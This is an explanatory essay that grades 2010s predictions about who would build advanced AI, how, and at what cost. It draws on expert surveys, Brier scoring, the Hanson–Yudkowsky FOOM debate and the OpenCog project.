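# How 2010s predictions about who would build advanced AI, how, and at what cost turned out

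## What was predicted and how a prediction can be graded

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do work that takes intelligence when people do it. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers, philosophers, journalists and officials made many public predictions about advanced AI, a loose term for anything from systems far better than those of the day to machines that match people at nearly all work. They disagreed about who would build it, what kind of system it would be, and what it would cost.

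Answers to each of these questions varied widely. The builder might be a few independent programmers, a university laboratory, a company or a government. The system might follow rules written by hand, imitate a scanned human brain, or learn nearly everything from data. It might cost as little as a desktop computer or as much as a national research programme. A forecaster could easily be right about one question and wrong about another. For example, someone who expected Google to build advanced AI out of hand-written rules would have chosen a good candidate for the builder but the wrong method.

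The answers also depend on one another. If advanced AI needs only one more clever idea, a few people with ordinary computers might build it cheaply, but if it needs an enormous amount of computation, only an organisation that can pay for that has a chance. Two correct answers from the same person may therefore rest on one correct belief, and counting them as separate successes could overstate how much that person got right.

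### The field in 2012

AI research in 2012 still took place largely at universities, and researchers did not agree on a method. Some wrote knowledge down by hand. The best-known such project, Cyc, combined a huge database of facts with a program that drew logical conclusions from them. Others preferred statistical methods such as support vector machines, which sort examples into classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of an argument about AI that began in 2008, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the designs he had seen at conferences on general AI. Yudkowsky said they differed so much that he could hardly imagine any two of the programs exchanging what they had learned.

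Neural networks were an unfashionable method among these. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its developers set the strengths of the connections at random, then run the network on many examples, adjusting the strengths after each one to make the right answer more likely. Deep learning means doing this with networks of many layers. In the 1990s Yann LeCun's networks read handwriting well enough for banks to use them to process cheques, but they did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on. Timothy B. Lee, who tells this history in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (2024), took an AI course at Princeton in 2008 and came away thinking neural networks had become a backwater.

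A contest changed their standing. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and then Stanford, had spent more than two years assembling ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, against the advice of colleagues who doubted that so much data would help. From 2010 she invited teams to compete at labelling a smaller set of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011. The 2011 winner barely improved on the previous year's result, and Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

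In 2012, a team from the University of Toronto entered the neural network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, whose many small processors can work on parts of the same calculation at once. AlexNet put the correct label among its five best guesses 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the 2011 winner. Understanding AI points out that AlexNet differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s except in size, and that a network LeCun described in 1998 had a thousandth as many parameters.

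Google bought the Toronto team's new company within months for $44 million. By 2016, according to Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*, companies had hired away many, and by some counts most, of the professors who specialised in deep learning.

People at the time could draw several lessons from AlexNet, though in retrospect it looks like a preview of what followed. 1a3orn thinks the graphics cards mattered most, because they allowed a far bigger network. Lee gives much of the credit to Li's photographs. He also takes the story as a warning against conventional wisdom, which by 2024 was that ever larger networks would keep getting better. AlexNet was a poor guide to later costs, since three people built it with hardware that a hobbyist could buy.

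### The outcome by December 2026

By December 2026 the strongest AI models came from a few companies. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI led the rankings in early November, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a frontier increasingly concentrated among a small number of organisations. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about three months behind. All of these systems are large neural networks, and developing them takes vast amounts of compute, the calculation used to train or run an AI system. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts the computing commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI at hundreds of billions of dollars each. Those commitments cover running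 models as well as training them, but few people in 2012 named sums close to that for either purpose.

### Grading a forecast made in words

Most of the predictions from those years carry no probability, and many carry no date. Five grades cover them.

| Grade | When it applies | An invented forecast from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Every part that anyone can check matches events up to December 2026 | "In 2026 a company, and no university, will have the strongest AI." |
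| Partial hit | One part matches and a separate part fails | "A company will have the strongest AI, and it will run on hand-written rules." |
| Miss | The central claim fails | "In 2026 the strongest AI will be the work of a lone programmer." |
| Unresolved | The claim could still turn out either way | "A government will build the first machine that can do all human work." |
| Too vague to grade | People who agree on the facts still disagree on whether the forecast came true | "Progress will depend on real insight." |

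The hardest forecasters to grade are those who never made a clean statement of this kind but argued for a general picture over many essays. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, for example, disagreed about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow all its rivals. 1a3orn's *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* grades their debate by asking whose view would have left a believer less surprised by what came next. This test is useful when a view has not been refuted outright, as with the AI project Cyc, which Hanson thought promising and Yudkowsky thought hopeless. Cyc still has customers, and nobody can rule out a late success, so Hanson's opinion has not been strictly disproved. But anyone who held it in 2008 would have been very surprised by the next fifteen years, so 1a3orn gives the point to Yudkowsky.

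This relies on ordinary probability theory. Suppose an outcome was 60% likely under one view and 20% likely under a rival view. If the outcome happens, it favours the first view by three to one. The weakness is that neither debater wrote down most of these percentages, so the judge has to estimate them afterwards, already knowing what happened.

Zack M. Davis had made this complaint a year before the review appeared, in a comment on Jotto999's essay *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). He wrote that explaining after the fact why events fit one's own view better is hardly more difficult than rationalising the view in the first place, and that doing so does not produce a track record. The response to the review partly supports him. 1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner on whether AI systems would be able to share what they had learned. Readers commenting under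 *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought Yudkowsky should get that point, one of them because developers mostly retrain each system without reusing anything. Another commenter wrote that a prediction may have been astrology all along if people still seriously dispute how it turned out after its time has passed.

That seems too harsh as a general verdict. The same readers agreed more when events differed greatly from what was expected. One who thought Yudkowsky had the better of the debate still listed his dismissal of simple, scaled-up neural networks among his major mistakes. So the surprise test works for coarse differences between two views that expected opposite things. When informed readers judge the same facts differently, the fair grade is "too vague".

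### Scoring a stated probability

When a forecaster does give a probability, arithmetic can replace much of this judgment. The usual tool comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters were "playing the system", announcing whatever would look best under the scoring rules in place of what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes the temptation. For yes-or-no questions, its common modern form is

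Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

where n is the number of forecasts, f is the probability stated for an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and need halving.)

Take an imaginary forecaster who made three statements in 2012 about the strongest AI system of 2026.

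| Statement | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company will build it | 0.8 | Yes (1) | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| It will be a neural network | 0.6 | Yes (1) | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| An ordinary university grant could pay for its training | 0.7 | No (0) | 0.7² = 0.49 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.69, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.23. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did only slightly better than that, despite leaning the right way two times out of three. A forecaster who made the same three calls with complete certainty would have scored (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

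Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but announces q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they announce 70% and 0.30 if they announce 100%.

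A Brier score means little without a baseline. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster scored just under 0.10 on the halved scale. Someone who knew only the overall frequency and forecast 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.21. Meteorologists can get this frequency from rainfall records, but there is no comparable record of how often large companies end up controlling new technologies. Each person also made far too few forecasts to separate skill from luck.

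### Where grading goes wrong

Vague wording makes predictions hardest to grade, because a sentence can sound definite and still be vague. Yudkowsky held that only a few insights, perhaps ten, separated the AI of his day from human-level AI. 1a3orn found two ways to read this claim. Events looked more like Hanson's view if it meant that progress would come from a few great discoveries rather than many small refinements, but more like Yudkowsky's if it meant that a structurally simple system would turn out to be very capable. The original text does not settle which reading is right.

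A grade has to rest on what the forecaster wrote at the time, because memory is unreliable, including the forecaster's own. Years after the debate, Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no special cortex for designing cars, which hinted that general-purpose systems would work. 1a3orn searched the roughly 700-page record of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument, though Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else.

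Hindsight also makes people whose forecasts were wrong look more foolish than they were. When the chip maker Nvidia released the software that later let researchers train neural networks on its cards, investors saw no market for it, and by the end of 2008 the company's share price had fallen by 70%. A researcher who dismissed neural networks in 2011 could cite two years of ImageNet results as evidence. Such a forecast counts as a miss, but whether a forecast came true does not prove whether the reasoning behind it was good.

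A grade also depends on which predictions are chosen. People remember the predictions that were strikingly right or wrong, and a critic can build nearly any record from those. Ben Garfinkel acknowledged this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), where he labelled his own examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. 1a3orn tried to limit the problem by grading one long document, but skimmed the parts that seemed irrelevant and admitted that some predictions might have been missed. This approach also doesn't correct for the choice of document, since people still read this particular debate because its participants became well known.

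Finally, many forecasts concerned human-level AI, and these remain unresolved, however strongly the evidence from existing systems favors one answer. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, still expects language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text) to level off before they become truly dangerous, and a different, more brain-like kind of AI to overtake them. *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (Shapira, 2025) sets out his position. If he is right, the leading systems of 2026 are weak evidence of what the first human-level machine will be. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Jotto999's essay that nobody could yet settle the bet on whether simulated brains or AI written from scratch would come first, though he thought the likely outcome was already clear. Forecasts about who would lead the field in the 2020s, or with what sort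 of machine, can be graded now.

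## What surveyed experts expected

A survey avoids part of the selection problem because everyone in a defined group answers the same question, and nobody can later leave out the answers that turned out badly. Several teams polled AI researchers between 2011 and 2019. Most of their questions were about when human-level AI would arrive, which nobody can grade yet, but a few touched on who would build it, how, and with what resources.

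### The builder: a conference poll in 2011

The survey question that asked most directly who would build advanced AI predates AlexNet. On 16 January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, polled attendees at its conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports on 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. It defines human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can stand in for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents gave a probability that each type of organisation would build it first: industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, or something else.

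Respondents gave the most weight to industry, academia and the military, and generally gave less to small groups and open-source projects. The answers for the three leading types did not differ significantly, but 35 responses are too few to detect a moderate difference, so respondents may not have thought them equally likely. Since the three were close and small groups also got some weight, industry's average share can't have been much above a third.

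This forecast is unresolved because it concerns a machine that does not exist yet. If the leading systems of 2026 are any guide, the respondents were right to favour large organisations over small ones but did not foresee that companies would move well ahead of universities and militaries. One respondent remarked that military AI draws on industry and academia anyway. Sandberg and Bostrom added that a state would presumably take over a breakthrough of strategic interest, though companies still ran the leading projects in December 2026.

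Another question on the same form was how closely the first such machine would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer. Another 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. This is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The question is also unresolved, and a modern neural network would be hard to classify anyway, because its units are loosely inspired by brain cells but engineers don't copy any actual brain.

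Respondents could also name a milestone that would convince them human-level AI was less than five years off. Eight of the 24 published answers mention emulating or uploading an animal or a brain, with animals ranging from a mouse to a monkey. One mentions very cheap conventional computers, alongside quantum computing and toddler-level intelligence, and none mentions neural networks.

One question on the form can now be scored: whether IBM's computer Watson would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in a match a month later. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5% chance, and it won. That forecast has a squared error of about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast (lower is better). One result is little evidence of forecasting skill, and Sandberg and Bostrom described the poll as an informal one of an already self-selected group.

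### The method: 170 replies in 2012 and 2013

Bostrom then ran a larger survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They sent a questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, just after AlexNet's win. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

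| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Total | 549 | 170 | 31% |

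The first question was which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI. Respondents could tick as many of 17 boxes as they liked.

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (programs that join modules for memory, reasoning and so on) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
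| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (AI that learns through a body) | 34.9% |
| A method currently unknown to anyone | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Another method already known to someone | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| No method at all will ever contribute | 17.8% |
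| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

This ranking is weak evidence that the experts favoured the wrong approaches. Neural networks, hardware and data, the ingredients of every leading system in 2026, come fourth, fifth and sixth, behind cognitive science and two approaches modelled on the mind or brain. But the shares add up to about 474%, so the average respondent chose nearly five options, and choosing one could mean either that it was the answer or that it would probably help a bit. The gap between first and fourth place is about 14 people.

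The published totals also don't show how many respondents ticked neural networks, hardware and datasets together, as someone who foresaw the systems of the 2020s would have done. The share could be anywhere from zero to 35.5%. Even a respondent who ticked all three may have pictured something other than one big network trained on an enormous amount of text.

Some respondents also seem to have answered carelessly or in protest. About 30 ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". But when Müller and Bostrom then asked by what year HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing, only two of the 170 chose "never". Most of the 30 must either have skipped that question or contradicted their earlier answer by giving a date.

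Müller and Bostrom did not treat the list as a forecast either. They put it first partly to "prime" respondents to think about what HLMI involves before guessing a date, and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". They also hoped to learn whether respondents who favored one approach expected HLMI sooner than others did, but found no relevant link. The fair grade for the table as a whole is "too vague".

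Whole brain emulation was the only approach on which the four groups differed significantly: 46% of the AGI group selected it, but none of the most-cited authors did. Only 29 of the hundred most-cited authors replied, so a few of the others may have favored emulation, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. No leading AI system of 2026 came from an emulated brain, so on the evidence to date the most-cited authors judged this approach better, although it remains unresolved which route will first reach human-level AI. They were no more likely than the philosophers to pick neural networks, so being an eminent AI researcher did not noticeably help respondents foresee that method's success.

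The respondents' expertise is open to question. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI, and that researchers who specialise in general intelligence might be less cautious than their colleagues. The AGI group supplied 42% of all the replies. People who think the whole topic is confused may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom checked for this bias by pressing 28 non-respondents by personal email, but got only three more replies, too few to show whether non-respondents held different views.

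Sandberg and Bostrom mention an earlier survey with a similar result on method, in which people at a 2009 AGI conference strongly favoured designs that combined several paradigms. Müller and Bostrom say it had 21 respondents.

### The resources: machine-learning researchers in 2016

By 2016 deep learning had taken over much of the field, and the next survey went to machine-learning researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to all 1,634 people who had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Of the respondents, 82% worked at universities and 21% in industry; some worked in both.

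The researchers who surveyed experts asked what had driven progress in AI, but not who would build advanced AI. The research group AI Impacts published the answers in full in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Each respondent saw three of five imaginary histories of the previous decade, chosen at random, and estimated how much less AI would have advanced in each.

| What had been different over the decade | Median answer | Answers |
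|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% less progress | 71 |
| Computing costs fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% less | 64 |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% less | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% less | 68 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% less | 59 |

The medians can add up to 210% without contradiction. If progress depends on both chips and ideas, losing half of either can halve that progress. The cuts also differ in size. In the hardware scenario, a dollar at the end of the decade buys a quarter as much computing as it actually did, while each of the other scenarios halves an input.

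Even so, the answers show that many working researchers in 2016 gave cheap computing about as much credit for progress as clever algorithms, and thought that losing half the researchers would have slowed progress the least of the five scenarios. That view fits well with what followed, but the answers are too vague to grade as a forecast of method or cost. The question covered past progress, which each respondent defined for themselves, and it concerned the price of hardware, not how much of it a laboratory might buy. A respondent could believe that falling prices had caused half of all progress and still expect training budgets to stay modest. The questionnaire's funding scenario used the example of an average laboratory with $20 million a year, a tiny sum beside the computing commitments of 2026.

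### Scoring the 2016 dates

The 2016 respondents also made forecasts specific enough to score. Each saw four of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Half of the respondents gave the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

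Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the median answers with what AI could publicly do in February 2023. Because the survey's definition allowed a year for development, he counted forecasts falling within five and a half years of the survey. By his count, the researchers had expected AI to achieve about 9 of the 32 tasks by then, and it had achieved 10. He acknowledged that many of these judgments were subjective and gave a range of 7 to 15.

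Two versions of Levermore's article are in circulation, one with a Brier score of 0.19 and the other with a corrected score of 0.21. According to a note in the edited version, the score rose because he changed his mind on 3 March 2023 about two tasks, beating the best players at the video game StarCraft and explaining a game-playing program's moves. The milestone table in the corrected version confirms the higher score. Under his rules, it contains one forecast of 90%, seven of 50% and 24 of 10%. The squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes add up to 6.80, which divided by the 32 forecasts gives 0.2125.

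Almost all of the difference comes from one task, "explain the moves". The researchers had given it 10%, so reversing the verdict raises its squared gap from 0.01 to 0.81. They had given StarCraft 50%, so its squared gap is 0.25 either way. The score should be trusted only loosely, because it changes this much when a judge reconsiders a single task.

Levermore thought the researchers had done fairly well with a score of 0.21, where lower is better. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The researchers would have scored about 0.26 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each in two-thirds of the time. But they barely beat a tougher baseline. Ten of the 32 tasks happened, about 31%, and answering 31% to every question would have scored 0.215. Choosing 31% requires hindsight, whereas the researchers had a good sense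 in advance of how much would happen overall, but a weak sense of which tasks would come first.

Levermore's method puts the researchers at a slight disadvantage because he rounded their probabilities down. They gave simple Python programming a 10% chance by year three and 50% by year ten, so he used 10% for year five and a half, although a smooth curve would have given a higher figure. He also counted a task as unachieved unless someone had publicly achieved it, whether or not any laboratory had tried.

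He concluded that progress had been faster than expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics. Some of his verdicts are now out of date. He marked the history essay as not yet achieved, but soon afterwards commented that he thought the language model GPT-4 met the standard. The largest errors were outside the period he assessed. The experts' median date for an even chance of AI proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals was 2066, and for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest it was 2051. AI had done both by December 2026.

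### The same questions six years later

Grace repeated the survey with the same wording in summer 2022, and the results cast doubt on the first round. The essayist Scott Alexander graded both rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He thought the 2016 panel had been strikingly accurate, with six tasks arriving earlier than its median dates and six later. The 2022 panel did badly. Nine tasks arrived earlier than it expected and none later, and it had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

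| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved, in Alexander's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

The panel predicted that AI would take years to do some tasks it had already done. Respondents may have assumed that the survey listed only tasks AI couldn't yet do, but that wouldn't explain their error on five other milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years. ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released three months after the survey closed, met all five by Alexander's grading.

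He thinks respondents gave whatever delay felt right for the difficulty of a task, rather than really consulting a model of AI progress. They said about three years if it sounded easy, five to ten if middling, and fifty if hard. People who reason like this will give the same delay whenever someone asks. If an essay-writing AI arrived in 2023, an answer of "seven years" would have been accurate in 2016, but a similar answer would have been far off in 2022. He tested this explanation by measuring how far the predicted dates had moved between the surveys. They would not have moved if respondents had firm beliefs about the dates, and would have moved six years if respondents were answering purely from habit. The median shift was three years.

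This seems at least partly right, because the 2016 answers depended heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task within 45 years, but put the same chance of every occupation being automated at 122 years, though the first logically includes the second. A change of wording would not shift settled views by 77 years, so the 0.21 owes something to luck.

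Even perfectly accurate dates would reveal little about who respondents expected to build AI, or how. A researcher who expected AI to write school essays by 2023 might have pictured a university program with hand-written grammar rules, and the forecast would still have counted as correct. The definition of "feasible" assumed a well-resourced laboratory, which could have belonged to Google or a government. Respondents considered each task separately, so they had no natural way to predict that a single system would do many of them, as ChatGPT did.

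### Trust in the builders

By 2019, surveyors were asking researchers how far they trusted particular organisations. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 authors from the same two conferences in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents rated from 0 to 3 how far they would trust each organisation to act in the public's interest if it were in a position to shape advanced AI strongly.

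Researchers placed the most trust in scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies, which had average scores above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among companies, researchers trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft the most, and Facebook was the least trusted American company. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military a score of 0.73.

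None of this is a forecast, so it can't be graded, and quoting it as evidence of what researchers expected is a misreading. Zhang and colleagues remark that the neutral scientific organisations ranked highest for trust played a relatively small part in developing AI.

The American public saw the military quite differently. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe polled a representative sample of 2,000 adults (*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The US military was among the institutions people trusted most, averaging 1.56 on the same scale, while the United Nations averaged only 1.06. This question too was about who should be in charge of advanced AI, or at least who could be trusted with it, rather than who would build it first.

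The Centre for the Governance of AI published the public's one forecast in *High-level machine intelligence*. The median respondent saw a 54% chance that machines would outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. Pooling the answers by the method Grace and colleagues had used gives a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016. The researchers' definition was stricter, requiring machines to beat people at every task, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained such a wide gap. Both forecasts are unresolved. Because 54% is close to even odds, neither outcome in 2028 would be strong evidence for or against the public's forecast.

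### Twenty-three named opinions

Surveys of anonymous researchers can't show what any one person got right. For that, the most useful source from the period is a book of interviews by the writer Martin Ford. Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, spoke to 23 prominent figures:

- Yoshua Bengio, Nick Bostrom, Cynthia Breazeal, Rodney Brooks, Jeff Dean and Rana el Kaliouby
- Oren Etzioni, David Ferrucci, Barbara Grosz, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and Bryan Johnson
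- Daphne Koller, Ray Kurzweil, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, James Manyika and Gary Marcus
- Andrew Ng, Judea Pearl, Daniela Rus, Stuart Russell and Josh Tenenbaum

Ford's list is useful because he drew it up in 2018, before he could know who would later look wise or foolish. But his selection was biased because he wanted people who were already eminent, and by 2018 several of them owed their eminence to deep learning. This criterion excluded little-known researchers with unfashionable views.

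Ford asked each of them for a date by which human-level AI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Five declined. The Verge reported that the other 18 guesses averaged 2099 and that only two people let Ford attach their names: Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google, who said 2029, and Brooks, a roboticist, who said 2200. Without Brooks's guess, the average would still be about 2093.

The experts were just as divided about method. According to a reviewer cited in Mind Matters (2019), they disagreed over whether the field already had most of the basic tools it needed. Ford told the news site Axios that AI researchers disagree about nearly everything in their field (*A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, 2018).

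Neither of the named dates has arrived, though Kurzweil's is only three years away. Alongside Brooks's date, Axios reported his nearer prediction that machines in 2029 will be only as smart as a mouse. That prediction is too vague to grade because Brooks did not say which kind of intelligence he meant. The AI of 2026 can write a program, which a mouse can't, but most robots are worse than a mouse at finding their way through an unfamiliar barn.

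## The view that a small team with a new idea would build it

The conference-goers Sandberg and Bostrom polled in 2011 thought small independent groups less likely than companies, universities or the military to build human-level AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a small group to do it. He worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit he had helped found in the hope that it would build such an AI itself. He argued the point with Robin Hanson on their shared blog in late 2008, and they debated it again before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the whole exchange.

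Nobody can yet say who was right in their main dispute, over whether one AI could outgrow all its rivals within weeks or even hours. But each man supported his answer with claims about what makes a mind powerful, and there is now a good deal of evidence about those claims.

### Why a basement might be enough

Yudkowsky pictured a programming team much like the ones that already existed. Its members would add a few deep new insights of their own to what other people had published, and work in private until they had a program clever enough to rewrite itself. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this scenario.

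His evidence that few insights were missing came largely from biology. He said that human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information and that at least 90% of it is probably junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the design of the entire body, and only part of that can be for the brain. He thought the brain was simpler than Windows Vista, Microsoft's operating system at the time. He also compared what cognitive scientists understood with what they didn't, and guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough. He admitted this number was more intuition than measurement.

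Another argument was based on chimpanzees. They share about 95% of our DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and their brains have almost exactly the same areas as ours. The two lines split about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have added much complicated machinery. Yet only humans do science. The conclusion was that a fairly small change in a mind's design can produce an enormous change in what it can do.

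Human brains are also about four times as large, but Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that most of the difference between us and our ape-like ancestors must lie in the brain's algorithms, the procedures by which it handles information. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size were all that separated us from those ancestors, they would have become human much sooner. He expected that in AI, too, better design would matter more than greater size or speed, which would in turn matter more than extra copies.

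Yudkowsky argued that a few people could beat the rest of the world if their program could improve itself, a process he compared to a nuclear chain reaction. In a simplified version, let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, a hundred improvements lead to fifty more, then twenty-five, and the process dies out after about a hundred extra. If k is 1.5, they lead to 150, then 225, and growth continues until something stops it, so a small team would only have to get its program's k above 1.

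In 2008 he also suspected that a mind roughly as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the day, or maybe even one from 1996, because evolution had left the brain badly designed and its cells are very slow. He called this a "very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it", a caveat that matters when people quote the estimate against him.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that a machine with a short design would be cheap to build. The size of the genome limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but it is little evidence of the work needed to turn a newborn into a competent adult, which takes about twenty years of learning. Likewise, the program that defines a large language model can be quite short, yet training the model takes a building full of chips. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that intelligence has a short design and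 still be wrong that a small team could afford to build it.

Yudkowsky's own 2013 paper contains an argument that points towards big budgets. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if better algorithms had only let our ancestors think equally well with less brain tissue, their brains would have shrunk. Their brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more worth having, just as efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. Similarly, better methods after 2012 made larger AI training runs more worthwhile, which favoured organisations that could pay for them.

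### The plan he rejected

In December 2008, Yudkowsky listed several ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to calculate how many operations the brain performs each second, raise enough venture capital to buy a supercomputer that fast, and run the best available neural networks on it. He thought such plans amounted to "imagining yourself hitting the AI problem with a really big rock". When an acquaintance asked if he was using neural networks, he answered, "I think emphatically not."

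He conceded that a belief in building AI this way was "not necessarily false", and that copying a brain in detail or simulating evolution on a gigantic computer would work eventually. He did not say this of the supercomputer running neural networks. At Jane Street he said that success would come from finding bright researchers and giving them time, not from adding more people or computers.

This is the clearest wrong prediction in the debate, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later did something very close to the plan at the top of Yudkowsky's list. He had a separate objection to that plan, that people who don't understand their AI can't predict whether it will behave well. The success of neural networks doesn't answer that objection.

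By 2013 Yudkowsky had widened his view, writing that the decisive project might belong to a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government. He also wrote that somebody with money might apply an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms "which don't entirely fail to scale". He deserves some credit for this, particularly for naming Google, but his list covers most kinds of organisation with money to spend, and he gave no probabilities.

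### OpenCog, a small project that tried

Some people set out to build human-level AI with a small team. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and entrepreneur, started OpenCog in 2008 as an open-source project. He was also director of research at Yudkowsky's institute for a time. Yudkowsky recalled, with some irritation, that critics had told the institute to develop software and hire someone with academic credentials. He said it got OpenCog and Goertzel but won hardly any more respect.

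OpenCog's programmers stored knowledge in a single large network of concepts and links, with numbers recording how likely each item was to be true and how much priority it should get. Several programs worked on this network together, including one that drew uncertain conclusions from the stored knowledge and another that bred small programs by trial and selection. Goertzel hoped that when one method got stuck, the others would help. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey had selected this sort of combined design slightly more often than neural networks.

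In a long review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) described the technology of the time as "still pretty far from human-level AGI". He nevertheless expected human-level AI in one to two decades, while the surveyed experts he cited expected it in three to four. His window runs from 2025 to 2035, so the prediction is still unresolved. OpenCog's approach has done badly so far, as none of the leading systems of 2026 uses its design.

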